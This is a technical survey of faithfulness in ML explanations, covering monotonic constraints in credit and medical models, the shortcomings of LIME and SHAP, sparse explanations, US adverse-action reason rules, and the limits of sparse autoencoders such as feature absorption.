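Many credit models use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the earlier ones' errors. A sum of increasing functions is also increasing, as *DISSOLVR* (2026) proves for boosted trees, so the software only has to make each tree monotone.

Suppose the predicted risk must not fall as debt rises, and a tree's first split separates borrowers with low debt from those with high debt. The algorithm calculates a value for each side, say 0.3 for low debt and 0.6 for high debt. These are in the right order, so it accepts the split. If the low-debt side had the higher value, the algorithm would reject the split and try another. *Monotonic Constraints*, a documentation page for the boosting library XGBoost, warns that rejecting splits this way can eliminate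 every candidate and leave a tree unnecessarily shallow.

Later splits could still break the order, for example by giving some low-debt borrowers a value of 0.9, so the algorithm also limits the values of the leaves, which are the tree's final groups. As of 2020, the boosting library LightGBM set the limit halfway between the two sides' values, here at 0.45. Every leaf on the low-debt side had to be at or below 0.45, and every leaf on the high-debt side had to be at or above it.

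That limit is stricter than monotonicity requires. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows this with an example that also works for loans. Suppose the tree next splits the high-debt side by income, with values of 0.8 for poorer borrowers and 0.5 for richer ones. The correct value for poorer borrowers with low debt is 0.7. Monotonicity allows this because equally poor borrowers with high debt have a higher value, 0.8, but LightGBM's limit reduces it to 0.45. A method that compares only leaves that differ in debt alone keeps the 0.7, so the error of 0.25 comes from the algorithm, not from monotonicity. On US census data, the best method tried in the paper lowered the model's loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its best point.

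### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much predictive performance models lose under a monotonicity constraint, using five public datasets on loans and company bankruptcies. For each dataset, Koklev trained pairs of models to predict default, one with the constraint and one without, in three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). Both models in a pair had the same training data, test data and features, and Koklev tuned them over the same range of settings.

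The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the relative loss:

price = (AUC without the constraint − AUC with it) ÷ AUC without the constraint

A fall from 0.800 to 0.784 is a 2% drop in the score. Because guessing scores 0.5, the fall removes about 5% of the model's advantage over guessing.

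Koklev also measured how the constraint affects the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The score is sensitive to calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 10% actually default. Lower scores are better. The table gives the percentage increase in the score under the constraint, as a range across the three libraries, so a negative value means that the constrained model did better.

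| Dataset | Records | Constrained features | Price in AUC | Price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loans between individuals) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer credit) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% |
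| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% |

The constraint barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. It reduced performance most on the Polish dataset, where AUC understates the loss because only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt. The area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on how well the model identifies those few companies, fell by 14–16%.

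Koklev suggests that the performance loss from monotonicity constraints depends on how many features are constrained relative to the amount of data. The table is consistent with this, but five datasets that differ in many ways cannot establish it. The German dataset adds little evidence because its test set had only 300 borrowers, and none of its measured losses was clearly different from zero.

These losses come from constraints that were likely to fit, because Koklev constrained a feature only if economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data supported a direction. Even so, some of the directions describe averages. In the Taiwanese data, the model could not predict a lower risk for a single borrower than for a married one with an otherwise identical record, because single borrowers default more often on average.

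To test the effect of badly chosen constraints, Koklev retrained the XGBoost models with every direction reversed. On average, the reversed constraints worsened AUC by 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the original constraints, and Brier score by 11.0%, compared with 3.0%. On Give Me Some Credit, the loss in AUC rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. If risk rises with missed payments but the model can only predict that it falls, the model can usually do no better than ignore missed payments. The test therefore largely measures how much the models' accuracy depended on the constrained features.

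Koklev also takes the result as evidence that the original directions were right. The evidence is weakest for the Polish data, where reversing the directions made the loss in AUC only about 1.6 times as large. The original constraints already caused a large loss there, so some of them may have been wrong.

All of these reduce the model's accuracy but not the explanation's faithfulness, because the statement "more debt never lowers the risk" is exactly true of a model that obeys the constraint.

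That sentence can still mislead if another feature carries the same information. In Garve's thread, the Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana warns that a model will use correlated features to get around a constraint. Suppose a bank records the same debt in two fields, constrains only the first, and gets a model whose risk score is 2 × (first field) − 3 × (second field). The score rises with the first field, as required, but each extra unit of debt raises both fields and so lowers the score by 1. Real features rarely match so exactly, but partial overlap is common. InterpretML's developers usually recommend editing a model's curves after training instead of constraining them during training, unless the true relationship is certain to be monotone.

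### One sign for an effect that changes direction

Explanations often suggest that a feature's effect runs in a single direction, even when the model has no such constraint. Methods such as LIME give each feature one signed score, and a reader who sees "body weight: +0.4" will probably conclude that a higher weight means a higher risk. But for many health risks, both very low and very high values are dangerous.

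*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines when the sign of a feature's score is correct. Scores are locally qualitatively faithful if, for small enough changes around each input, raising a feature with a positive score raises the output and lowering it lowers the output, and the reverse holds for negative scores. They are globally faithful if this holds for changes of any size. Strong faithfulness adds that a feature with a score of zero must have no effect.

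A model might compute risk as f(x) = (x − 5)², where x is a health measurement between 0 and 10. At x = 4 the risk is 1 and falls as x rises, so a negative score is locally faithful, but it is correct only for increases of less than 2. The risk is back to 1 at x = 6 and reaches 9 at x = 8. At x = 4.9 the negative score is correct only for increases of less than 0.2. No sign is globally faithful at x = 4 or x = 4.9. At x = 5 the slope is zero, but a score of zero would wrongly imply that the measurement has no effect, when a change in either direction raises the risk.

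Potyka and colleagues prove that for smooth models the gradient always gives locally faithful scores, and that no locally faithful score has the opposite sign. They also prove that the gradient is globally faithful if the model is monotone. One sign per feature is therefore enough to describe the direction of effects in a monotone model, but not in a model where a feature's effect changes direction.

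Popular explanation methods can get the sign of an effect wrong even for monotone models. Potyka and colleagues tested several on logistic regression, a model whose weights show the true direction of every effect. LIME's scores ranked the features almost as the weights did, with average correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 on three datasets. For SILO, which fits a linear model to similar training examples, the correlation fell to 0.38 on breast cancer data. In one case from that data, SILO gave a score of −0.583 to a feature whose weight was +2.260.

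SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, had correlations between −0.07 and 0.27. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not capture the model's behavior, but SHAP scores don't measure the direction of a feature's effect. In a linear model, a patient with a below-average body mass index gets a negative SHAP score for it even if a higher index always raises the predicted risk. The score is correct as a comparison with the average patient, but someone who reads it as a direction will wrongly conclude that a higher index lowers the risk.

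### A U-shaped effect under a one-way constraint

An explainer could show a whole curve instead of a single score, but require that the curve never fall. Isotonic regression produces such a curve by replacing neighboring values that are in the wrong order with their average, and repeating this until every value is in order. According to *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021), the result has the smallest squared error of any monotone curve.

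For f(x) = (x − 5)², with all values of x from 0 to 10 equally common, the procedure averages the falling half with part of the rising half. The result is flat up to some point c and then follows f exactly. The flat part must equal the average of f from 0 to c, and it must meet the curve at c:

[(c − 5)³ + 125] ÷ 3c = (c − 5)²

The solution is c = 7.5, which makes the flat part 6.25. The average squared error is 35.2, compared with 55.6 for a constant guess. The curve therefore explains 37% of the variance, while a curve without the constraint could explain all of it.

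A reader of this explanation would conclude that the measurement makes no difference below 7.5, although the model's risk falls from 25 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 5. The largest error is at x = 0, where the risk is at its maximum but the explanation gives its lowest value. A curve that may only fall also explains 37%, because f is symmetric, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either direction. The best straight line is flat and explains 0%.

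The loss of faithfulness depends on the inputs. If every patient had a value between 5 and 10, the best increasing curve would be exact. The explainer can also avoid the loss by describing the effect in terms of distance from 5, since risk always rises with that distance. This is similar to replacing "debts" with "no debts" in a positive-only explanation, except that the explainer must first know where the effect changes direction.

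A model of pneumonia deaths in Caruana, Lou and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) assigns the lowest risk to body temperatures of 36–40°C, a somewhat higher risk to 32–36°C, and a much higher risk to temperatures above 40.5°C. An explanation that allowed risk only to rise with temperature would hide the danger of a low temperature.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The same model also learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Researchers first found this pattern in the mid-1990s, while trying to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the pattern appeared in the rules of a less accurate, readable system. Because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Treatment there worked so well that fewer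 of them died than in the general population.

The pattern was real, but it described patients who had received intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered people with asthma. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They could have corrected that error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but they could see and change it.

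Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The curves again showed the asthma pattern, as well as two the 1990s project had missed: lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

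If the model had been forbidden to let asthma lower the risk, its asthma term would probably have been close to zero. Nobody would then have had a reason to ask how hospitals treated these patients, or to look for the same problem elsewhere. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the pattern is not always a mistake, since an insurer forecasting deaths under current treatment would want to keep it. Caruana therefore recommends leaving such features in the data and making the model easy to inspect and edit.

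The opposing argument is that a model with no asthma effect is safer for deciding whom to admit than one with the effect reversed. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. In its data on 435 patients, the cancer returned in 45% of patients at the least advanced stage but only 28% of those at the next stage, probably because doctors treated advanced disease more aggressively. An XGBoost model learned the same pattern. When Abbas and colleagues raised a patient's stage by one step and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell 74% of the time.

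Abbas and colleagues then retrained the model so that worse disease could not lower the predicted risk. AUC was 0.723 with the constraint and 0.718 without it, a difference well within chance. The constrained model almost stopped using stage, rather than treating advanced disease as more dangerous, and predicted just as well from other features. They consider this the right outcome, because the misleading pattern would not hold in a clinic that assigned treatment differently.

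The constraint also corrected errors that contradicted the data's overall pattern. Patients with more tumors had more recurrences, as doctors would expect, but the unconstrained model lowered the predicted risk in 20% of the tests that increased the number of tumors.

Abbas and colleagues partly avoid hiding such patterns by testing an unconstrained model for reversed effects before applying the constraint. But their test changes one feature at a time, so it would miss a treatment pattern that the model picks up indirectly through other features. They reduce this risk by leaving out combined features that contain the cancer's stage.

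The safety argument applies only when the model itself is constrained. If a hospital constrained only the explanation of its pneumonia model, the explanation would show no effect of asthma, but the model would still recommend sending patients with asthma home. Even a constrained model would not show how dangerous pneumonia is for people with untreated asthma, because hospitals had usually treated the patients in the data. That estimate would have to come from doctors or other data.

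## Short lists of reasons (sparsity in the inputs)

Even an explanation with only positive or one-way effects can be too long to read. A credit model with 100 inputs may have 100 effects, and a text classifier may have one for every word in a document. The usual remedy is sparsity, which limits the explanation to a few input features.

### How LIME chooses its features

LIME's text explanations give at most K words a nonzero weight. A document with 100 different words has about 17 trillion possible lists of ten, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut instead of trying them all. They start with Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty to the squared error:

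λ · Σ |w_j|

Here w_j is the weight of word j. When λ is very large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, words gain nonzero weights, roughly in order of how much they improve the fit, and LIME stops when K words have nonzero weights. The penalty also shrinks those weights, so LIME then refits them by least squares without the penalty.

Ribeiro and colleagues used the same K for every document, whether one word or fifty determined the label. They noted that K could vary with the input or with how much a user can handle, but left this to later work.

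Even a short list of reasons can reveal a serious fault. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One bad reason was enough to show that the classifier would fail on other text. A list of good reasons is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the list may leave out bad ones.

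### What a list of three leaves out

Suppose a bank's model adds up points toward refusing a loan. For one applicant, a recent default contributes 2 points and twenty smaller problems contribute 0.2 each, for a total of 6. A list of three reasons covers 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.4 points, or 40% of the score. Covering 80% would take fifteen reasons. The short list looks complete because it doesn't mention the other eighteen problems. If the bank refuses anyone with 3 points or more, the applicant could fix all three listed problems and still be refused with 3.6 points.

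The usual measure of fidelity, R², barely reflects the gap. If a tester removes each problem at random half the time, the variance each one causes depends on the square of its points. The default contributes 4 and each small problem 0.04, so the list of three accounts for 4.08 of the total 4.80, an R² of 0.85.

The choice of the two small problems is also arbitrary, because all twenty are tied. LIME would pick two based on chance differences in its samples, and would then overstate their effect. It decides at random how many features to keep in each altered copy, so a copy that contains one feature is more likely than average to contain others. When LIME refits using only the three listed features, their weights therefore include some of the effect of the features left out. If LIME counted all copies equally, rather than giving more weight to those close to the original, the three weights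 would be about 2.7, 0.9 and 0.9 instead of 2, 0.2 and 0.2.

Overlapping features can push the main reason off the list. If a short credit history contributes 1.2 points and three similar measures of debt contribute 1 each, a one-reason list includes only the credit history, although debt contributes 3 in total. The explainer can fix this by merging the three measures into one. Lasso instead tends to keep one such feature and drop the others, and small changes in the sample can determine which one it keeps.

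Interactions cause a different problem, because a feature may matter only in combination with another. Suppose a fraud model flags a payment whenever the card and the shop are in different countries. If cards and shops are each split evenly between two countries and paired at random, the model flags half of the payments for each card country and half for each shop country. A linear model therefore gives both features a weight of zero, and the list omits everything the fraud model uses. "The countries differ" would be an exact one-item explanation, but the explanation method must include that combination among its candidates, and twenty features have 190 possible pairs.

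### Excerpts that read as phrases

Instead of summarizing a finished model, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, build the short list into the model itself. One network, the generator, reads a text and selects some of its words, which form the rationale. Another network, the encoder, receives only those words and makes the prediction. Nobody tells the generator which words are right. The two networks train together to minimize

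‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_(t−1)|

Here x is the text, y is the correct output and enc(z, x) is the encoder's prediction. z_t is 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 otherwise. The λ₁ term penalizes each kept word. The λ₂ term penalizes each place where a kept word meets a dropped one, so that the excerpt reads as phrases instead of scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, with λ₂ set to twice λ₁. A six-word phrase from the middle of a review, such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", has a penalty of 6λ₁ for its words and 4λ₁ for its two breaks, or 10λ₁ in total. Six separate words have twelve breaks and a total penalty of 30λ₁.

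Penalizing breaks between selected and unselected words makes the excerpt easier to read but distorts which words are selected. An isolated word adds 5λ₁ to the penalty, while a word that extends a selected phrase adds only λ₁, so a lone "not" must improve the prediction five times as much to be selected. Selecting irrelevant words can also lower the penalty. Filling a three-word gap between two phrases adds 3λ₁ but removes two breaks, which subtracts 4λ₁.

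In 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences described the beer's appearance, smell or palate (how it feels in the mouth). The generator selected only 7–14% of the text. Of the words it selected, 96% were in the marked sentences for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Selecting words by their attention weights gave 81%, 88% and 65%. These figures measure agreement with human readers, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

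Correlated features were a problem here too. Reviewers who liked one aspect of a beer usually liked the others, with an average correlation of 0.64 between ratings, so a model could learn to predict the smell rating from comments about taste. Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

The encoder's only input is the excerpt, which is a stronger guarantee than LIME offers. But the generator processes the whole review, so in principle it could predict the rating and pass on any words that the encoder had learned to associate with that rating. The excerpt would then accurately record the encoder's input but would not explain the rating.

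In a second test, the model searched a forum for similar questions. Excerpts containing 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a measure of search quality, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. The constraint may have helped by removing irrelevant detail. However, the question titles alone, with 10% of the words, scored 60.0. The generator could have chosen the title, so its excerpts scored lower because it failed to find the best short ones, not because they were short.

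### Sparse attention

Other researchers tried to get short lists from attention weights. The standard formula for these weights, softmax, gives every word some weight. An alternative called sparsemax can give a word a weight of exactly zero, because it chooses the nonnegative weights adding up to 1 that are nearest to the raw scores. For three words with raw scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Several papers had promoted sparse attention weights as a way to make models more interpretable.

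*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested that claim on two sentiment datasets and one topic dataset, using two kinds of network. The paper points out that attention usually applies to internal representations, not to words. Each representation has a position in the text, but the network has already mixed in information from other positions. A zero weight on the seventh representation therefore doesn't mean that the model didn't use the seventh word.

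Meister and colleagues measured the mixing by calculating how widely the influence on each representation was spread across the input words. Their scale runs from 0, where one word has all the influence, to 1, where every word has the same amount. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. On film reviews, both networks had a value of 0.72 with sparsemax, which is equivalent to about 28 words in a 100-word text sharing the influence equally.

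They also compared attention weights with gradient and deletion measures of how much each word affected the prediction. On the film reviews, agreement weakened as they made attention sparser. They suggest that a network restricted to a few representations may pack information from more words into them. If so, the constraint shortens the visible list without reducing the number of words the model uses.

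Meister and colleagues caution that their measures of word importance are not a ground truth. They also cite a 2020 study by Marcos Treviso and André Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful by another measure. Meister and colleagues' result is best read as evidence against assuming that sparse weights identify a few important words.

### The legal version

US law requires lenders to give short lists of reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these to be the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* rules out answers such as "you did not reach our qualifying score". The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than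 four are unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and it forbids leaving out any principal reason. But the lender need not state which way a factor counted. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Accuracy and brevity can conflict. For the applicant with 6 points, the twenty small problems account for two thirds of the score, but none of them alone looks like a principal reason. The commentary sets no threshold for how much a factor must contribute. A lender could reasonably name only the default, and the applicant would not learn that the small problems alone were enough for a refusal.

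Even when a scoring system is readable, the list of reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB allows lenders to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give similar results. Suppose an applicant scores 20 for income and 10 for credit history. People who barely passed average 25 and 18, so by that comparison the main reason is credit history, with a gap of 8. All applicants average 35 and 20, which makes income the main reason, with a gap of 15. Two lenders using the same scoring system could therefore give this applicant different main reasons, and both would comply.

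The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms. In the second, the CFPB had told lenders that use AI not to rely on its standard checklist if the listed reasons did not match the real ones. The withdrawal did not remove the commentary's accuracy requirement.

The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes two further rules from 2026. The April rule narrowed lenders' liability for discrimination, and none of its listed changes concerns the reasons applicants receive. When a commenter argued that lenders would have to change their refusal notices, the CFPB replied that the rule created no new obligations. The May rule dropped reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, which will make it harder for outsiders to check how lenders choose the reasons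 they give small-business applicants.

### Short explanations that are exactly true

A short list of reasons may explain a model's decision exactly even if it summarizes the model's score poorly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, argue that people mostly want to know why a model made a particular decision about them, and that one or two features may be enough to explain it even if the model uses a hundred.

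Their measure, the sparse explanation value (SEV), compares a person x with a reference x̃. The reference has typical values, such as the average income and the most common type of housing. The model f must give the two different predictions, here 1 for the person (high risk) and 0 for the reference (low risk). The measure has two versions:

SEV⁻ = min ‖1 − b‖₀ such that f(b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ x̃) = 0

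SEV⁺ = min ‖b‖₀ such that f(b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ x̃) = 1

The list b has a 1 for each feature set to the person's value and a 0 for each set to the reference value. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ‖ ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. SEV⁻ is therefore the smallest number of the person's values that one must replace with the reference's typical values to reverse the decision. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the person's values that one must add to the reference to produce the decision.

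In one illustration, an applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and wants to borrow $5,000–10,000. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Reversing the applicant's result requires changing both the housing and the loan amount, so SEV⁻ is 2. Each answer is exactly true of the model, because the method runs the model on the altered cases instead of fitting a surrogate.

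Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees on six datasets. The table gives the range of average values across these models, before any attempt to reduce those values. The Diabetes range covers only the logistic regressions.

| Dataset and prediction | Records | Features | SEV⁺ | SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 32,561 | 14 | 2.0–3.0 | 1.1–1.2 |
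| FICO (late loan payments) | 10,459 | 23 | 1.0–1.3 | 2.5–3.6 |
| German Credit (default) | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.3–1.7 |
| MIMIC-III (death in hospital) | 48,786 | 14 | 4.3–5.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 7 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Diabetes (return to hospital) | 101,766 | 33 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Most of the averages are below 3, so short and exact explanations of single decisions are common. But the two versions measure different things and can give very different numbers. On MIMIC-III, replacing about one value was usually enough to reverse a prediction of death, while producing that prediction from a typical patient's values took four or five replacements.

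The loan applicant with 6 points shows why. Suppose the reference has none of the 21 problems and the bank refuses at 5 points. Without the default, the applicant would have 4 points and get the loan, so SEV⁻ is 1. But the default leads to refusal only when combined with at least fifteen of the small problems, so SEV⁺ is 16. Telling the applicant that they were refused because of the default would therefore overstate its role, even though they would have been approved without it. If the bank refuses at 3 points instead, even SEV⁻ is 7, and removing the problems on a list of four reasons could not reverse the decision.

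Ranking features by attribution is a poor way to find these minimal changes. Sun and colleagues ranked features by LIME and SHAP scores and replaced them in that order until the prediction changed. For boosted trees on COMPAS, this meant replacing about half of the seven features on average, compared with 1.1 features for SEV⁻.

The choice of reference keeps explanations sensible but can hide faults in the model. Sun and colleagues compare SEV⁻ with DiCE, a method that may change features to values other than the typical ones. For one defendant, SEV⁻ reversed a prediction of reoffending by lowering the number of prior crimes from 2 to 1, while DiCE did so by raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5. The DiCE explanation, which Sun and colleagues call nonsensical, is an equally true description of the model, and an overseer would want to know that more juvenile crimes can lower the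 predicted risk.

Excluding features that people cannot change from explanations can also conceal bias in the model, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. When they excluded age and sex from explanations of a linear model on COMPAS, 34% of the predictions had no explanation.

They also trained models to have lower SEVs, which can reduce the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness. For the neural network on Adult, average SEV⁺ fell from 2.97 to 1.01 and accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84. For logistic regression on Diabetes, lowering SEV⁻ from 1.5 to 1.0 reduced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.56, although they describe the accuracy losses from this training as negligible.

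### Small models that match large ones

If a model uses only a few features, its explanation can list them all. Cynthia Rudin, one of Sun's co-authors, has long argued that small models often match large ones on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning. The accuracy results from the SEV experiments mostly support this. For the Adult dataset, Sun and colleagues split categories such as occupation into separate yes/no columns, which turned 14 features into 107 columns. One of the logistic regressions set 88% of its weights to zero, leaving about 13 columns. Its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the neural network and 0.93 for boosted trees. On COMPAS, all four models scored 0.73. On FICO, the logistic regressions scored 0.78 and the other two models 0.79 and 0.80.

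A list of 13 weights is longer than the four reasons the CFPB has in mind, but it is complete. A lender using such a model could still send each applicant a short list and let a regulator check it against the full one.

MIMIC-III is the exception, with an AUC of 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.85 for the other two models. All four models were given the same 14 features. Logistic regression assigns each feature an effect in a single direction, which does not suit measurements such as temperature, so its lower AUC may come more from the shape of the effects than from the number of features.

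## Few active features inside the model (sparsity in the activations)

A short list of inputs leaves out everything that happens between the input and the output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same kind of limit to the activations inside the model. An SAE may have millions of features, but it rebuilds the activations for each token (a word or word fragment) from a few dozen or a few hundred of them, few enough for a patient person to read their labels. The explanation omits any part of the activations that those features fail to rebuild.

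### How much a few features can rebuild

Designers limit the number of active features either directly, by keeping only the k strongest, or indirectly, through a penalty on feature strength weighted by λ. Loosening the limit improves the reconstruction, but with diminishing returns.

OpenAI measured this on GPT-4 in 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes and fitted a formula to their errors. For a dictionary of 16 million features, the formula gives roughly these values:

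| Active features per token | FVE | Share of variance that no larger dictionary would recover |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

Reading sixteen times as many labels raises FVE by only 0.11. The last column comes from a term in the formula that depends on the number of active features but not on dictionary size. By this estimate, most of the missing variance would remain even with an unlimited dictionary.

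The effect on GPT-4's predictions looks small on one measure and large on another. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructed activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Good reconstruction does not determine which features an SAE learns, whether the activations are real or artificial. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 or 50 million tokens, loss recovered was very close to that of the full-data SAEs, but the features were much less similar. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the full-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. More data would not necessarily close the gap,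 since earlier researchers found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features.

Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activations can have several equally good explanations. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71), and the activations are (1, 2). They can be described as 1 of a plus 2 of b, or as 1 of b plus 1.41 of c. Both descriptions use two active features and have no error, but a reader would see different labels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different features on some inputs. It also proves that the choice of features becomes nearly unique if those that occur together are close to perpendicular. The paper's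 redesigned SAE, which allows negative strengths as AbsTopK does, was more stable between training runs and had a lower reconstruction error than a standard TopK SAE.

### Shrinkage

In the ReLU design, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength, so the SAE underestimates the features that stay active. If the amount is 0.5, true strengths of 5 and 1 become 4.5 and 0.5, and a feature with a strength of 0.4 disappears. Shrinkage also distorts comparisons, because the first feature was 5 times as strong as the second and now looks 9 times as strong. The SAE could avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

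TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they limit the number of active features and do not penalize strength. Another solution is a penalty that levels off. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, whose method comes up again below, charge each feature

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the feature's strength, ‖W‖ is the length of its output directions and c is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and flattens out near 1. When the quantity in brackets reaches 3, the slope is about 1% of its value at zero, so a strong feature has almost nothing to gain from shrinking. Including ‖W‖ means that longer directions don't reduce the charge.

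### A remainder that the model still uses

The variance that SAEs missed in GPT-2's activations was concentrated in directions that mattered to the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 by comparing two changes to the activations. One replaced them with an SAE's reconstruction, and the other moved them the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's next-word predictions at least twice as much, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

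The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct also has a pattern. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activations could predict about half of this error. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly had high error on the same passages. Someone who reads only the labels of the active features can't see this pattern.

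### Absorption

A feature can also be inactive on inputs that its label describes. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". On "snake", the model's activations might have a strength of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, s for the first letter and n for the word. Two features with those directions would rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ.

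The SAE can reduce the penalty to 1.41λ by changing the "snake" feature's direction to a mixture of s and n. That feature alone, with a strength of 1.41, then reconstructs the activations exactly. In a TopK SAE, the change frees one of the k places for another feature. But the "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "snake", or the reconstruction would include s twice, so it becomes a feature for words that start with S, except "snake".

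The label is unlikely to mention the exception. The language model that writes it is given passages where the feature is active, with words such as "sun", "silver" and "song", so it labels the feature "starts with S". The automated interpretability score will rarely reveal the mistake, because few of the test passages contain "snake".

David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied how the model represents a word's first letter, because anyone can check the correct answer. For each letter, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, which showed that the information was present. They then looked for words where the classifier was right but the SAE's feature for that letter was inactive, and checked whether another active feature supplied the information. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words starting with S was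 inactive on "short", and a feature for that word supplied the information instead. They found absorption in every SAE they tested.

The example with "snake" suggests that absorption comes from the objective, so more training should not fix it. Consistent with this, Ghosh and colleagues found that their SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens. A bigger dictionary may make the problem worse, since it has room for more specific features that can take over from general ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Individual features covered fewer of the prompts as the dictionary grew.

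Researchers have tried to protect the general features. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, must also produce a reasonable reconstruction from only the first part of their dictionary, which favors putting broad features there. In practice, the usual fix is to group features with related meanings by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but they note that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

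### Whether readable features are useful

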